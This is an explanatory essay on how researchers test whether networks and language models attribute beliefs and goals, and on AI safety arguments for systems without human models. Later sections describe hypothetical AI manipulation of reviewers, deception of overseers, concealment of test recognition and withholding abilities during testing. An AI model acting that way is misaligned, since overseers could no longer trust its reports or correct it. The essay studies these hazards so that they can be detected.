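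The same information therefore affected one kind of answer but not the other. A network could likewise use an attributed belief to answer questions about a target but ignore it when predicting the target's actions. ToMnet's design would allow this. A researcher who claims that a network uses an attributed belief has to specify which output the belief should change.

### A network with a place for beliefs

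One way to make an attributed belief editable is to build a network whose predictions must pass through that belief. Nigel Doering and colleagues did this in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. Their network predicts the behavior of simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and believes that certain places are open. All 24 places are open, so any belief that one is closed is false. For each trip, the simulator draws a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a place in that category that the pedestrian believes is open, then a nearly shortest path to it. The training data contain 2,040 trips by 15 pedestrians.

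The network reads ten past trips by a pedestrian, five recent ones and the beginning of the current one. From these it estimates the pedestrian's desires $\hat\pi$ and, for each place, the probability $\hat b$ that the pedestrian believes it is open. If someone often went to a place but has stopped going lately, for example, they may think it has closed. The last part of the network, the goal head $h$, then predicts the destination:

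$$\hat g=h(\hat\pi,\;\hat b,\;z_\tau),$$

where $z_\tau$ is a summary of the current path. The goal head receives nothing about past trips except through $\hat\pi$ and $\hat b$, so a researcher can change either one and run the goal head again.

Doering and colleagues compared this network with one that had the same inputs and training on desires and beliefs, but whose goal head received the summaries of past trips directly. They tested both on combinations of closed places that had not occurred in training. Given the whole path, the network with the restricted goal head predicted the right destination 51.87 percent of the time, and the other network 43.61 percent. For unseen pedestrians, the figures were 55.90 and 44.86 percent. A random guess would be right about 4 percent of the time.

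This advantage is uncertain. When Doering and colleagues retrained both networks with five random seeds and tested them on familiar combinations of closed places, the restricted network averaged 19.6 percent accuracy and the other averaged 25.3 percent. They conclude that the restricted network is competitive and editable, but do not claim that it always predicts better. They also tested a Bayesian model that combines how often a pedestrian has visited each place with how well the path so far fits each destination. This model is a goal-only observer because it has no variable for the pedestrian's beliefs. On the new combinations of closed places, it was right 34.0 percent of the time halfway along the path, almost the same as the restricted network's 34.4 percent.

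### Swapping a desire and closing a place

Editing the desires had a large effect on the prediction. Halfway along the path, Doering and colleagues replaced the inferred desires with an equal preference for the four places in another category, which raised the predicted probability of that category by about 34 percentage points on average. A milder edit, which used the average desires the network had inferred for trips to that category, raised it by about 15 points.

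The belief edit was tested on trips to one of a pedestrian's three favorite places. It marked the destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. Halfway along the path, the edit lowered the network's predicted probability for the destination by 1.5 percentage points for pedestrians from training and by 2.4 points for unseen ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, since the simulator never sends pedestrians to places they believe are closed. It could have fallen much further, because the network ranked the true destination first at the halfway point in about 36 percent of ordinary test trips.

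The evidence for even this small effect is stronger for unseen pedestrians than for familiar ones. Each pedestrian made about 32 of the test trips, so the trips are not independent. When Doering and colleagues averaged the results for each pedestrian first, the drop had a p-value of 0.0006 for unseen pedestrians and 0.052 for familiar ones.

The researchers also compared the edited network with the simulated pedestrians. They gave a pedestrian the edited belief or desire, let the simulator draw a new destination, and checked whether the network's edited prediction matched it. The network's first choice matched in 6 to 9 percent of belief edits and 9 to 22 percent of desire edits. The new destination was among its top five choices in 33 to 47 percent of cases, whereas five random guesses would include it about 21 percent of the time. When pedestrians had few false beliefs, marking the original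 destination as closed raised its probability by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points rather than lowering it.

### Good prediction without belief attribution

The network's estimates of beliefs were also poor. Doering and colleagues measured them with the F1 score, which combines two shares: how many of the places the network flagged as believed closed really were, and how many of the believed-closed places it flagged. The score was 33.3 percent. They compare this with the score of 0 for a model that calls every place open, but a model that calls every place closed is a harder baseline. Pedestrians believed about 13.5 percent of places to be closed, so this model would score

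$$\frac{2\times0.135\times1}{0.135+1}\approx 24\text{ percent}.$$

The network's overall accuracy on beliefs was 76.1 percent, lower than the 86.5 percent a model would get by always answering "open".

Doering and colleagues suspected that false beliefs were too rare for the network to learn from. They trained another version on pedestrians with more false beliefs, and its F1 score on test trips rose from 39 to 52 percent. But the score for calling every place closed also rose, from 24 to 46 percent, so the network's lead over that baseline shrank from 15 to 6 percentage points.

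A network without the belief variable $\hat b$ or the recent trips predicted destinations within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy, while a network without desires did much worse. Good prediction in this task therefore didn't require belief attribution. Doering and colleagues explain this by the small number of places that pedestrians believed were closed, and argue that the belief variable is there to allow edits. The small effect of those edits may even be appropriate. The goal head learned from estimated beliefs that were often wrong, so training favored giving them little weight.

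Belief training can help more in other tasks. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, trained a variant of ToMnet to predict actors' intentions and actions. The network needed less experience to predict accurately when it also learned to attribute beliefs, and the gain was larger for stretches of behavior that depended on beliefs. This shows that belief labels can be useful in training, but not that the network's predictions depend on the beliefs it attributes.

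In Doering and colleagues' experiment, the simulator supplied the correct desires and beliefs during training, and the design guaranteed that both could affect the prediction. The experiment shows that researchers can build a network with this structure. It doesn't show whether a network would develop the structure without being given the correct beliefs during training, and doing so would have had little benefit in this task.

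### Tracking characters' beliefs in language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, without labels for what characters believe. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how these models answer questions about beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. According to the prompt, characters have beliefs only about what they did or observed, and the right answer is otherwise "unknown". The main experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered more than 90 percent of such questions correctly.

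A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and each of its layers updates a list of numbers for every token. Prakash and colleagues used interchange interventions, in which they ran a model on two stories, copied some of these numbers from one run into the other, and observed how the answer changed. Before each experiment, they wrote down a step-by-step procedure that the model might be following and worked out what answer the procedure would give after the same change.

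In the proposed procedure, the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When asked about a character and a container, the model finds the drink that goes with both and retrieves that drink's marker, such as "second drink". It then uses the marker to retrieve the drink's name.

One experiment tested this by copying a model's activations at the last token of the prompt from its run on a second story into its run on the original. In the original story, beer came first and coffee second, and the right answer was coffee. The second story reversed the order of the characters and used new drinks, and the right answer was tea, which came first. The model answered "tea" when the activations were copied after layer 56, but "beer" when they were copied between layers 34 and 52, although beer was not the right answer for either story. Those layers evidently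 carried the marker "first drink", which the model then applied to the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

In another experiment, Prakash and colleagues used stories that state whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. If he can't, the model answers "unknown" when asked what he believes her cup contains. They took the model's activations for the sentences about who can see whom from a story in which Bob can see Carla, and copied them into its run on a story in which he can't. The answer changed from "unknown" to the drink in her cup, which would be correct if Bob had watched her.

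This is good evidence that the model uses a systematic procedure, but weaker evidence that the procedure is about belief. The model could use the marker "first drink" equally well to answer what Bob poured into the bottle. The visibility experiment is better evidence about belief, because it changes what Bob saw and not what happened. A useful control would make the same edit and ask what the cup really contains. The answer should remain "coffee" after the edit.

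The stories also leave out much of what the criterion requires. Each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea, so none has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues found signs that the model uses the same procedure on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs, but they could repeat only some of the experiments and call the evidence preliminary. The model also outputs what characters believe rather than predicting what they will do, so the experiments can't show whether it combines beliefs with goals.

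The later paper *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used interventions to explain mistakes by two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. The researchers asked questions such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is, then blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When an answer was right, blocking the paragraph with the event that settled the whole question made that answer more than 100,000 times less likely. Blocking the paragraphs that settled only part of the chain, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, had a much smaller effect.

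On questions with four nested beliefs, 75 percent of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's would have been correct for a shorter chain of beliefs. For these errors, blocking the paragraph that settled the shorter chain had the largest effect in 81 percent of cases for Gemma and 90 percent for Qwen. The models had apparently used evidence about the wrong perspective. You et al. could not have established this from the answers alone, because a wrong answer can match a shorter chain by coincidence. However, blocking a paragraph removes evidence rather than editing a belief, so it can't show that the models have a separate variable for what Amy believes.

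*Mechanist* (2026) reports separate attention heads, which move information between tokens in a language model, for two kinds of belief state. Adjusting these heads raised scores on belief questions by 15.3 points in a model with 410 million parameters, but by only 3.5 points in one with 2.8 billion. Higher scores are weaker evidence that the heads represent beliefs than a specific answer predicted in advance would be, because adjusting the heads might help for other reasons, such as directing the model to the relevant sentence.

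### A protocol for a game-playing agent

A game-playing observer usually outputs only its own moves, so the researcher needs a game in which the observer's best move depends on what the target will do. Suppose three closed chests contain a blue, a red and a green coin. The target wants one color and is about to open a chest. The observer earns a point by standing in front of the chest the target will choose. Sometimes someone rearranges the coins behind a curtain that blocks the target's view but not the observer's. In other rounds the observer is alone and has to fetch a coin itself.

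1. Record the observer's activations in many rounds. The color the target wants, where it believes each coin is, where the coins really are and its latest move should all vary independently. If every target wanted blue, "believes blue is on the left" and "will go left" would be the same thing, and no analysis could separate them.
2. Use half of the rounds to find the directions in which the activations change when only the target's belief changes. Do the same for its goal.
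3. Take a round from the other half, with activations $h_o$, and a second round, with activations $h_c$, in which the target has the desired belief. Replace only the part that lies along the belief directions. If the matrix $W$ picks out that part and $I$ is the identity matrix, the edited activations are $h_{\text{new}}=Wh_c+(I-W)h_o$. Prakash and colleagues used the same formula.
4. Before running any edits, write down which of the observer's moves should change, what they should change to, and which should stay the same.
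5. Repeat the experiment with random directions and edits of the same size. If these produce the same changes, the belief directions are nothing special.

Identifying the moves that should stay the same is as important as identifying those that should change. Editing the target's belief should make no difference when the observer fetches a coin for itself. It also shouldn't affect where the observer stands if the edit concerns only coins the target doesn't want.

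### Why a single edit is not enough

A behavior summary could also pass such a test. Suppose the observer has a variable that means only "the target will go left". Changing it to "the target will go right" would move the observer in front of the right-hand chest, just as editing a belief would.

An experiment by Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, shows how serious this objection is. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, only to predict the signals that two simple automata exchange. Each automaton has a few memory states and fixed probabilities for what to output and which state to enter next, but no goals or beliefs in the ordinary sense. The transformer still developed separate directions in its internal activity for the two automata. Replacing its estimate of one automaton's state moved the prediction about 98 percent of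 the way from the original to the correct one for the new state, although such edits didn't work for every automaton the researchers tried.

Ehrlich and colleagues call the estimate a belief, but it is the transformer's own belief about an automaton, not a belief that the transformer attributes to the automaton. They also prove that any pair of signal sequences can be described as the product of two interacting agents, so a neat division into two agents doesn't show that there were two. An observer can therefore pass a single-edit test almost perfectly without attributing a goal or belief to the system it predicts.

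Belief edits and goal edits should also combine correctly. Suppose the target wants the blue coin and believes that blue is on the left, red in the middle and green on the right. Someone swapped the blue and green coins while the curtain was closed. The table compares an observer that attributes goals and beliefs with one in which each edit adds a fixed amount to the score of each predicted move.

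| Edit to the observer | Prediction if it attributes goals and beliefs | Prediction if each edit only shifts the predicted move |
|---|---|---|
| None | left | left |
| Belief: blue and red exchanged | middle | middle |
| Belief: red and green exchanged | left | left |
| Goal: red instead of blue | middle | middle |
| Goal: red; belief: blue and red exchanged | left | middle |
| Goal: red; belief: red and green exchanged | right | middle |

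The two observers make the same prediction when only the goal or only the belief is edited, and different predictions in both cases where the two are edited together. In the fifth row, each edit alone moves the prediction from left to middle. Adding the two effects gives an even stronger prediction of "middle", but a target that wants red and believes it is on the left will go left. In the last row, the belief edit changes the prediction only when the goal is edited too, because the target originally wanted neither red nor green. When the observer fetches the blue coin for itself, it should go right in every row.

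Doering and colleagues edited desires and beliefs separately, but their network could also be used to test both edits together. After the inferred desire is changed from food to study, adding a belief that the pedestrian's favorite restaurant is closed should make almost no difference to the prediction, while adding a belief that their favorite library is closed should matter much more than it did before.

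The skeptic could propose a better summary that would pass every row. It would store where the target would go if it wanted the blue, red or green coin, with a separate variable that selects the color. But that variable represents the target's goal, and the stored locations record where the target would look for each coin, separately from where the coins actually are. In this game, attributing a goal and a belief involves little more than that.

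The record might still be only a list of destinations. To test this, a researcher could add rounds in which the target loses points if it gets the red coin, so that it avoids the chest where it believes the red coin is. If editing along the belief directions found in the ordinary rounds also changes which chest the observer expects the target to avoid, a list of places to look for coins doesn't explain the result. Edits can't answer Buckner's question of what makes such a variable represent a belief at all.

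A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. The researcher may have found the wrong directions, chosen the wrong layer or changed only one of several copies of the information. In the visibility experiment by Prakash and colleagues, copying only the sentences about who can see whom had no effect between layers 24 and 31, and neither did copying only the question and answer tokens. Copying both changed the answer. A researcher who had tried only one of these in those layers might have concluded that the model didn't represent who can see whom.

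## What it takes to show that a restricted system has no models of minds

Some AI safety researchers need to show that a system has no models of minds, because they think advanced AI would be safer if it knew very little about people. The evidence that a system lacks such models consists mostly of failed probes and edits, which matter much less to someone trying to show that a network attributes beliefs.

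### The case for AI without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that most plans for safe AI have the system learn what people want, approve of or do. It calls whatever the system learns this way a human model, and gives several reasons for caution about such models.

One reason to avoid human models is that they make audits less independent. Suppose an AI system designs mass transit for a new city, and engineers first try it on made-up city data. The designs look good and come with convincing arguments. This is better evidence that the designs are good if the system has learned only about transit, because a system that has learned what people approve of may produce designs that look good only because it knows what looks good to people. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures a student's knowledge less well if the student has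 studied past exams instead of the material.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose that one design in ten is good and that auditors approve 90 percent of the good ones. If the system has information only about transit, auditors might also approve 5 percent of the bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045), or about 67 percent. If the system has information about what auditors like, they might approve half of the bad ones, and the probability drops to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or about 17 percent.

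Avoiding human models doesn't remove this problem entirely. Engineers who reject flawed designs and then fix the system also select for systems whose flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, because it acts only when someone debugs the system rather than throughout the system's own search for a design.

Bugs are another reason to avoid models of people. If a programming error makes a system pursue the wrong thing without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would rather it pursued something abstract, such as solving puzzles, because a system that encodes human values with the sign reversed would pursue exactly what people don't want. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system hide its activity, find loopholes that people overlook, or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that detailed models of people might be conscious. They also say that a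 system built to predict people is more likely to contain agent-like parts, though they think the increase is small.

They concede that giving such a system useful work is hard, because information about what is useful usually comes from people's preferences. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about the people who designed it. They don't consider their arguments decisive, but they conclude that designers should decide early whether to model humans at all, since human models are worth having only if they are very good.

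### What oversight teaches a system

Garrabrant later debated the question with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, in a conversation published in 2021. By then Garrabrant's main reason had changed. He thought overseers might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about people, but he had little hope that they could tell whether it is modeling people legitimately or to manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be easier to forbid all thinking about people than to allow only the harmless kind. Overseers could enforce that ban only if they had a working test for the absence of models of people.

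Shah replied that modeling humans is a matter of degree and depends mainly on the system's task. A system that solves physics problems might learn little about people even if people train it. Garrabrant answered that the kind of feedback matters too. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of humans, but many plans for safe training also have people judge the system's reasoning. Nobody has a standard of good reasoning that is free of information about humans, so these judgments would teach the system about the people making them.

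Shah accepted this and said he had not appreciated it before. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about humans, though he admitted he had made up the number. He thought it would add perhaps 1 percent for a sales or marketing system.

The two safeguards are hard to combine. If designers give feedback on the system's reasoning, they teach it about people. If they don't, the system has to discover, through something like evolution, how to reason, and it may end up reasoning in ways nobody understands. Garrabrant wasn't sure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to work on both. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was far more likely to succeed.

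A system without human models seemed less risky to Shah if it was only somewhat smarter than people, but much more frightening if it was vastly smarter. A vastly smarter system might have goals and seek resources, which would give it reason to learn about the people around it, and it could do so very quickly. So a system that has no models of minds at the end of training may develop them soon afterwards.

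### What two restricted designs require

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger worked out a version of this idea, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Designers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which examine a network's internal workings, to make sure it doesn't represent anything outside those subjects. Hubinger argues that such a model would be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behavior.

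He doesn't think restricting the model to technical problems is enough, because it could still create other models that reason about people. He thinks designers could address this either by preventing the model from containing any learned process that searches for ways to achieve an objective, or by making sure that any such process optimizes only its immediate output. Both might be easier without human models, since modeling agents makes a system more likely to become an agent itself.

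STEM AI could produce large benefits through work on problems such as protein folding, but it couldn't help align other AI systems with human wishes, because that requires thinking about humans. Hubinger worries that it could speed up technological progress, including the development of advanced AI, without making that AI any safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie is a restricted system that may still use simple models of people. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines the behaviorist kind as one that doesn't model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The name comes from the psychologists who avoided talking about mental states. Showing that a system fits this definition means showing that it has no models of minds beyond a certain level of detail, which is a weaker claim than that it has none at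 all.

Even that requires a reliable way to detect whenever the system models a human or anything humans have partly affected, which includes almost everything on Earth. If people had to approve each new subject, a system that took up a new one every second would soon overwhelm them.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Arbital that people are unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argued that if an AI is under control only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. This is a good reason not to rely solely on a system having no models of minds. But the restriction still has some value if it holds, because a faulty system that can't anticipate people's mistakes has fewer ways to exploit them.

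Other safety proposals don't require showing that a system has no models of minds. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and only estimates probabilities. It is supposed to distinguish what is true from what people say, since people can lie or be mistaken. To do this well, it would probably have to represent something like people's false beliefs and intentions. Its safety would have to come from its lack of goals, because it is meant to understand people.

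### A strict criterion makes absence easy to claim

Researchers who want to show that a chimpanzee or a network attributes mental states are right to use strict criteria, because these keep them from giving it too much credit. But strict criteria weaken a claim that a system has no models of minds, because they let more systems count as having none.

Suppose researchers examine 100 restricted systems. Forty can predict how people will respond to them. Twenty of those also attribute goals, ten of the twenty also attribute false beliefs, and two of the ten also attribute beliefs about beliefs. The number of systems without "models of minds" then depends on the criterion, ranging from 60 if predicting responses is enough to count as having such a model to 98 if a system must have all four abilities.

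| Criterion for having models of minds | Systems that have them | Systems that don't | Systems that don't, but can predict people's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes beliefs about beliefs | 2 | 98 | 38 |
| Attributes false beliefs | 10 | 90 | 30 |
| Attributes goals | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Predicts people's responses | 40 | 60 | 0 |

A developer who used the criterion in the top row could truthfully report that 98 of the systems lack second-order attribution. Shortening this to "98 systems have no models of minds" would be misleading, because 18 of them attribute goals to people and another 20 can predict how people will respond.

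Controls against shortcuts have the same effect. To show belief attribution, a researcher has to rule out the clear-line rule, for example with the goggles test. But to show that a system can't exploit false beliefs, the researcher should count using the rule as a pass, because a system that tracks when someone last saw a thing can use that information whether or not it has the concept of belief. The only passes to exclude are those that rely on a flaw in the test itself, such as correct answers that tend to be longer than wrong ones, because such a flaw wouldn't help a system deceive anyone.

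Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* (2008) proposes a test with the right kind of bias for a related problem. Yudkowsky worried that an AI might model people in so much detail that the models were people themselves. The test returns 1 for every computation that is a person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else. A result of 0 therefore proves that the computation isn't a person, whereas a result of 1 leaves the question open.

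An absence test for models of minds should work like Yudkowsky's test, with two possible answers, "no models of minds" and "don't know". A test that always answers "don't know" never makes a dangerous mistake, but it is useless. Arbital's *Mindcrime* makes this point about his test and adds that a good test must also pass some complex programs that do useful work. The criterion for what counts as a model of a mind can also be too loose. If any information about humans counted, a system that designs door handles would fail because it contains information about hand size. How loose the criterion should be depends on what the developers are afraid of.

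### Which ability each hazard requires

Manipulation may require only accurate prediction of people's responses. Suppose a system that drafts funding requests has found that reviewers approve 70 percent of requests with a graph and 50 percent of those without one, so it starts adding graphs whether or not they are informative. It can do this without representing what the reviewers want or believe. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits also requires only prediction, since a system can learn which designs win approval without learning why. A developer who wants to rule out this hazard has to show that the system can't predict people's responses, because a system that fails tests of goal or belief attribution may still be able to predict them.

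A system with no knowledge of people can still predict their responses when those responses are correct, so showing that it has no models of minds can't require it to fail on every response. For example, a system that calculates how much weight a bridge can bear can also predict what a competent engineer will conclude about the bridge, but not where the engineer will go wrong. A manipulator most needs to know about people's mistakes, so a test for the hazard of manipulation should concentrate on whether the system can predict them.

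To deceive an overseer, a system needs something that serves the same function as a concept of false belief. It has to act differently depending on what the overseer has seen, so that the overseer ends up believing something false. A rule such as "change only the records that nobody has opened" could be enough. A system that doesn't distinguish the facts from what the overseer has had a chance to learn can't deceive deliberately, but it can still mislead people by accident or because training happened to reward misleading output.

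Acting on what overseers think the system knows requires second-order attribution. For example, a system might conceal that it has recognized a test because the testers would stop trusting its answers if they knew. But training could also produce this concealment as a habit, by penalizing the system whenever it mentioned a test. Failure on tests of second-order attribution therefore rules out only concealment that depends on what the testers would think.

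The worry about simulated people depends on how detailed the model is. A network that represents "Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket" with a single number attributes a false belief, but nobody would consider that number a person. A system might also predict someone by simulating their thought processes in great detail, without any variable that a researcher could label as a belief. *Mindcrime* points out that such a simulation could be conscious without being faithful to any particular human, because an efficient model that leaves parts of the mind abstract might still compute the rest in enough detail. Tests of attribution are therefore almost irrelevant to this hazard. A claim that a system contains no simulated people would have to rest on a limit on what the system computes, as it does for the behaviorist genie.

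### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

A linear probe's failure to find a target's belief is among the weakest evidence that a system doesn't represent that belief, though it is the most obvious. Suppose one unit of a network has the value 1 if the food is on the right and −1 if it is on the left, and another has the value 1 if the target knows where the food is and −1 if the target is mistaken. With two boxes, the product of these values always gives the target's belief, with 1 for right and −1 for left. But if all four combinations of values are equally common, a standard linear probe trained on the two units gives each box a probability of one half every time.

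A more powerful probe could find the product, but the probe itself might have learned the task. A network might also store what the target has seen and compute the target's belief only when needed.

Failing to find models of minds in a restricted system is more informative when the researcher has a positive control. To make one, the researcher trains a copy of the system on scenes with agents until it clearly uses the agents' false beliefs to predict their behavior, and then runs the same probes and edits on the copy. If these find representations of the agents' beliefs in the copy but not in the original, that is much stronger evidence that the original has none. If they find none in either, the method doesn't work on this kind of network.

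Garrabrant suggested looking for something broader than a particular variable. The check he had in mind resembles a test for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A participant in the discussion objected that mutual information by itself is too low a bar. A network trained on protein structures shares plenty of information with humans, for instance, because many of the proteins come from human bodies. The participant proposed subtracting what follows from physics and other background facts. If $M$ is the network's internal state, $H$ the facts about people and $W$ the background facts, the quantity is the conditional mutual information

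$$I(M;H\mid W).$$

For the protein network, $W$ would include biochemistry, and what remains should be close to zero. Nobody can compute this quantity for a large network, and Garrabrant said the right concept may not exist yet. The formula is still useful because it shows that any claim of absence depends on what counts as background.

### Comparing how fast networks learn

Another approach is to measure how quickly the system can learn about minds. A network that already has most of what it needs to predict people should learn to do so from few examples, even if it has never shown the ability. The researcher compares its learning speed with that of an untrained network of the same design and, ideally, one trained on something unrelated.

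Description-length probing turns this into a number. The researcher gives a probe the network's activations for a series of questions, such as which of two boxes a person will open. Before seeing each answer, the probe, which has learned only from the earlier answers, assigns a probability $p_i$ to each option. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the correct answer to question $i$, the total cost over $N$ questions is

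$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i .$$

The measure is a total in bits, and guessing on a two-way question adds one bit, so 1,000 guesses add 1,000 bits. A probe that soon becomes accurate has a much lower total. The measure also deals with the problem of powerful probes, because a probe that has to learn the task from scratch makes many mistakes first, and these raise its total.

Suppose that 1,000 questions about mistaken people require 900 bits with the untrained network and 400 with the restricted system. Training has saved 500 bits, but the savings may come from an ordinary ability such as keeping track of objects. The outdated photograph that Bloom and German discuss is a good control. Someone photographs food in the left box and then moves the food, and the system is asked where the food is in the photograph. This question has the same structure as the ones about mistaken people, but no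 mind is involved. If the restricted system also saves 480 bits on photographs, only 20 of the 500 bits are specific to beliefs. If it saves only 50, the other 450 need another explanation, and the researcher should not claim that the system has no models of minds.

A probe leaves the network unchanged, so it may miss an ability that the network could use after slight retraining. To look for such an ability, the researcher can retrain the whole network on a small number of examples. If the restricted system starts to predict what people with mistaken beliefs will do after 50 examples, and an untrained copy of the network needs 5,000, the restricted system was already close to having the ability.

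It may be impossible to tell whether the 50 examples revealed an existing ability or created a new one. This often doesn't matter for safety, because a system that will meet people after its release and can learn to exploit their mistakes from 50 encounters is hardly safer than one that could do so from the start. The learning-speed test is therefore also the best answer to Shah's worry that a powerful system would learn about humans later, although it can't rule out that a system will do so after becoming much more capable.

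### Sixty tests without a pass

However many tests a system fails, it might pass the next one. If its true pass rate is $p$, the probability that it fails all of $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The largest pass rate that still leaves at least a 5 percent chance of this result is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. No passes in 60 tests therefore gives an upper limit of about 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent, the researcher needs about 3,000 tests. Even a pass rate of 5 percent may be too high for a system that talks to people a million times, since it would allow for 50,000 successes.

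The formula only makes sense if guessing rarely produces a pass. On a question about two boxes, a guess is right half the time. The researcher could instead require a system to answer a set of ten varied questions correctly to pass, which a guesser would do about once in a thousand attempts. An observer that tracks beliefs but gets one question in ten wrong would pass about 35 percent of these sets, so it would almost certainly pass some of the sixty.

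The tests also have to be independent. If a researcher rewords six stories ten times each, and the system gets the same result on every version of a story, the sixty versions count as only six tests, and the limit is 39 percent instead of 5. The limit also applies only to the kind of situation the tests represent, so sixty failures on stories about boxes and chocolate provide no limit for conversations about money.

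More tests don't help if all the failures have the same cause. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of having the ability, and 40 percent of the systems that have it would fail every test because they can't handle the test format. After any number of failures, the probability that this system has the ability is still 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29 percent. Lowering that probability requires a different format or a positive control.

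A system could also withhold an ability during testing. If it did so because of what the testers would conclude, it would have to represent their beliefs about it, which is the kind of model its developers claim it lacks. Behavioral tests that show no sign of such a model therefore need support from evidence about the network's internals or its training data.

### A chess engine trained by self-play

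Chess is a good case to work through because everything in the training is under the designers' control. Consider an engine that has learned only by playing against itself. Its network sees the current position $s$ and estimates $v(s)$, the expected result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. To choose a move, the engine looks ahead. In simplified form, looking ahead by one move $a$ and one reply $b$, it computes

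$$\max_a\,\min_b\,v(s_{ab}),$$

where $s_{ab}$ is the position after both moves. The engine picks the move that is best for itself, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the engine.

The "min" in this formula predicts the opponent's behavior and assigns the opponent a goal, which is to beat the engine. So by the loosest criterion, the engine does have a model of another agent. It resembles the goal-only observer, except that it allows for only one goal, which the designers wrote into the search.

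The engine meets the criterion of separate goals and actions only if it could represent a different goal. Suppose an opponent is trying to lose and keeps offering its queen. The engine will take the queen, but its search will still predict strong replies, however many games the two have played. If the network's only input is the current position and it keeps nothing from earlier moves or games, its activations in that position will be the same whatever the opponent's aim. This is a much better argument for absence than a failed probe, because it follows from the design. The argument doesn't apply if the network's input also includes the last few positions, as it does in some engines. The researcher would then have to test whether recent moves change the engine's predictions about a particular opponent.

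The researcher can test transfer by measuring how well the engine predicts players it has not encountered. It will probably predict strong human players fairly well, since strong players often find the same good moves. Accurate predictions here don't show that it has a model of humans, for the same reason that the bridge system's predictions don't. Beginners' blunders are a better test, because an engine that has learned only good chess should predict them badly.

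The standard false-belief test doesn't apply, because both players can see every piece. But a player can overlook something, which comes close to having a false belief about the position. Suppose a sound move gives the engine an expected score of 0.6, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A trap gives it 1 if the opponent falls for it and 0.4 if not. Against a beginner who falls for it eight times in ten, the trap's expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Against a copy of the engine that never falls for it, the expected score is 0.4. An engine that sets the trap for beginners and plays the sound move against strong players has learned something about what each opponent will miss. The engine described here can't adapt its play this way, because it can't tell opponents apart.

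In a game like chess, where nothing is hidden, a player has no use for beliefs about what the opponent thinks the position is. But a poker player's success depends partly on what others believe about the player's cards. A claim that a chess engine has no models of minds therefore doesn't extend to a poker engine, even if both learned by self-play.

To apply the intervention criterion, the researcher can edit the search. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula makes the engine predict that the opponent will choose moves that help the engine, so the goal assigned to the opponent affects the engine's predictions. The engine has nothing similar to edit for the opponent's beliefs. The network may have an internal direction that represents a threat to the king, but changing it would change the engine's own estimate of the position, which it uses for both players.

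The claims that researchers could make about this engine differ greatly in how well they hold up.

| Claim about the engine | Can researchers defend it? |
|---|---|
| It has no model of any agent | No. Its search predicts the opponent's replies. |
| It attributes no goals | Only if a single built-in goal doesn't count. |
| It doesn't infer what a particular opponent wants | Yes, if it sees only the current position and remembers nothing else. |
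| It doesn't attribute false beliefs | Yes, since it uses one estimate of the position for both players. |
| It has no model of humans | Yes, apart from what the rules of chess reveal about the people who invented them. |
| It couldn't quickly learn to predict humans | Not without a test of learning speed. |

The test of learning speed needs its own control. A probe would learn to predict human blunders much faster from the engine's activations than from an untrained network's, because the engine's activations encode which moves are good. The researcher could also have the probe predict the mistakes of a weak chess program that looks only one move ahead. If the engine has the same advantage over the untrained network in both cases, information about which moves are good is enough to explain the result.

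### No models of humans and no models of any agent

The chess engine has a simple model of an agent but almost no information about humans. A network that predicts drivers' behavior from traffic statistics alone could have information about humans without modeling any agent. So "no models of humans" and "no models of any agent" are separate claims that need separate evidence.

The claim that a system has no models of humans depends mainly on its training data. If the data contain no text, videos, game records or judgments by people, information about people has few ways to get in. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in an automatically generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. The main ways such information could still get in are the choice of problems and any feedback from overseers. Developers can look for both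 by reviewing how they trained the system, without interpreting its activations.

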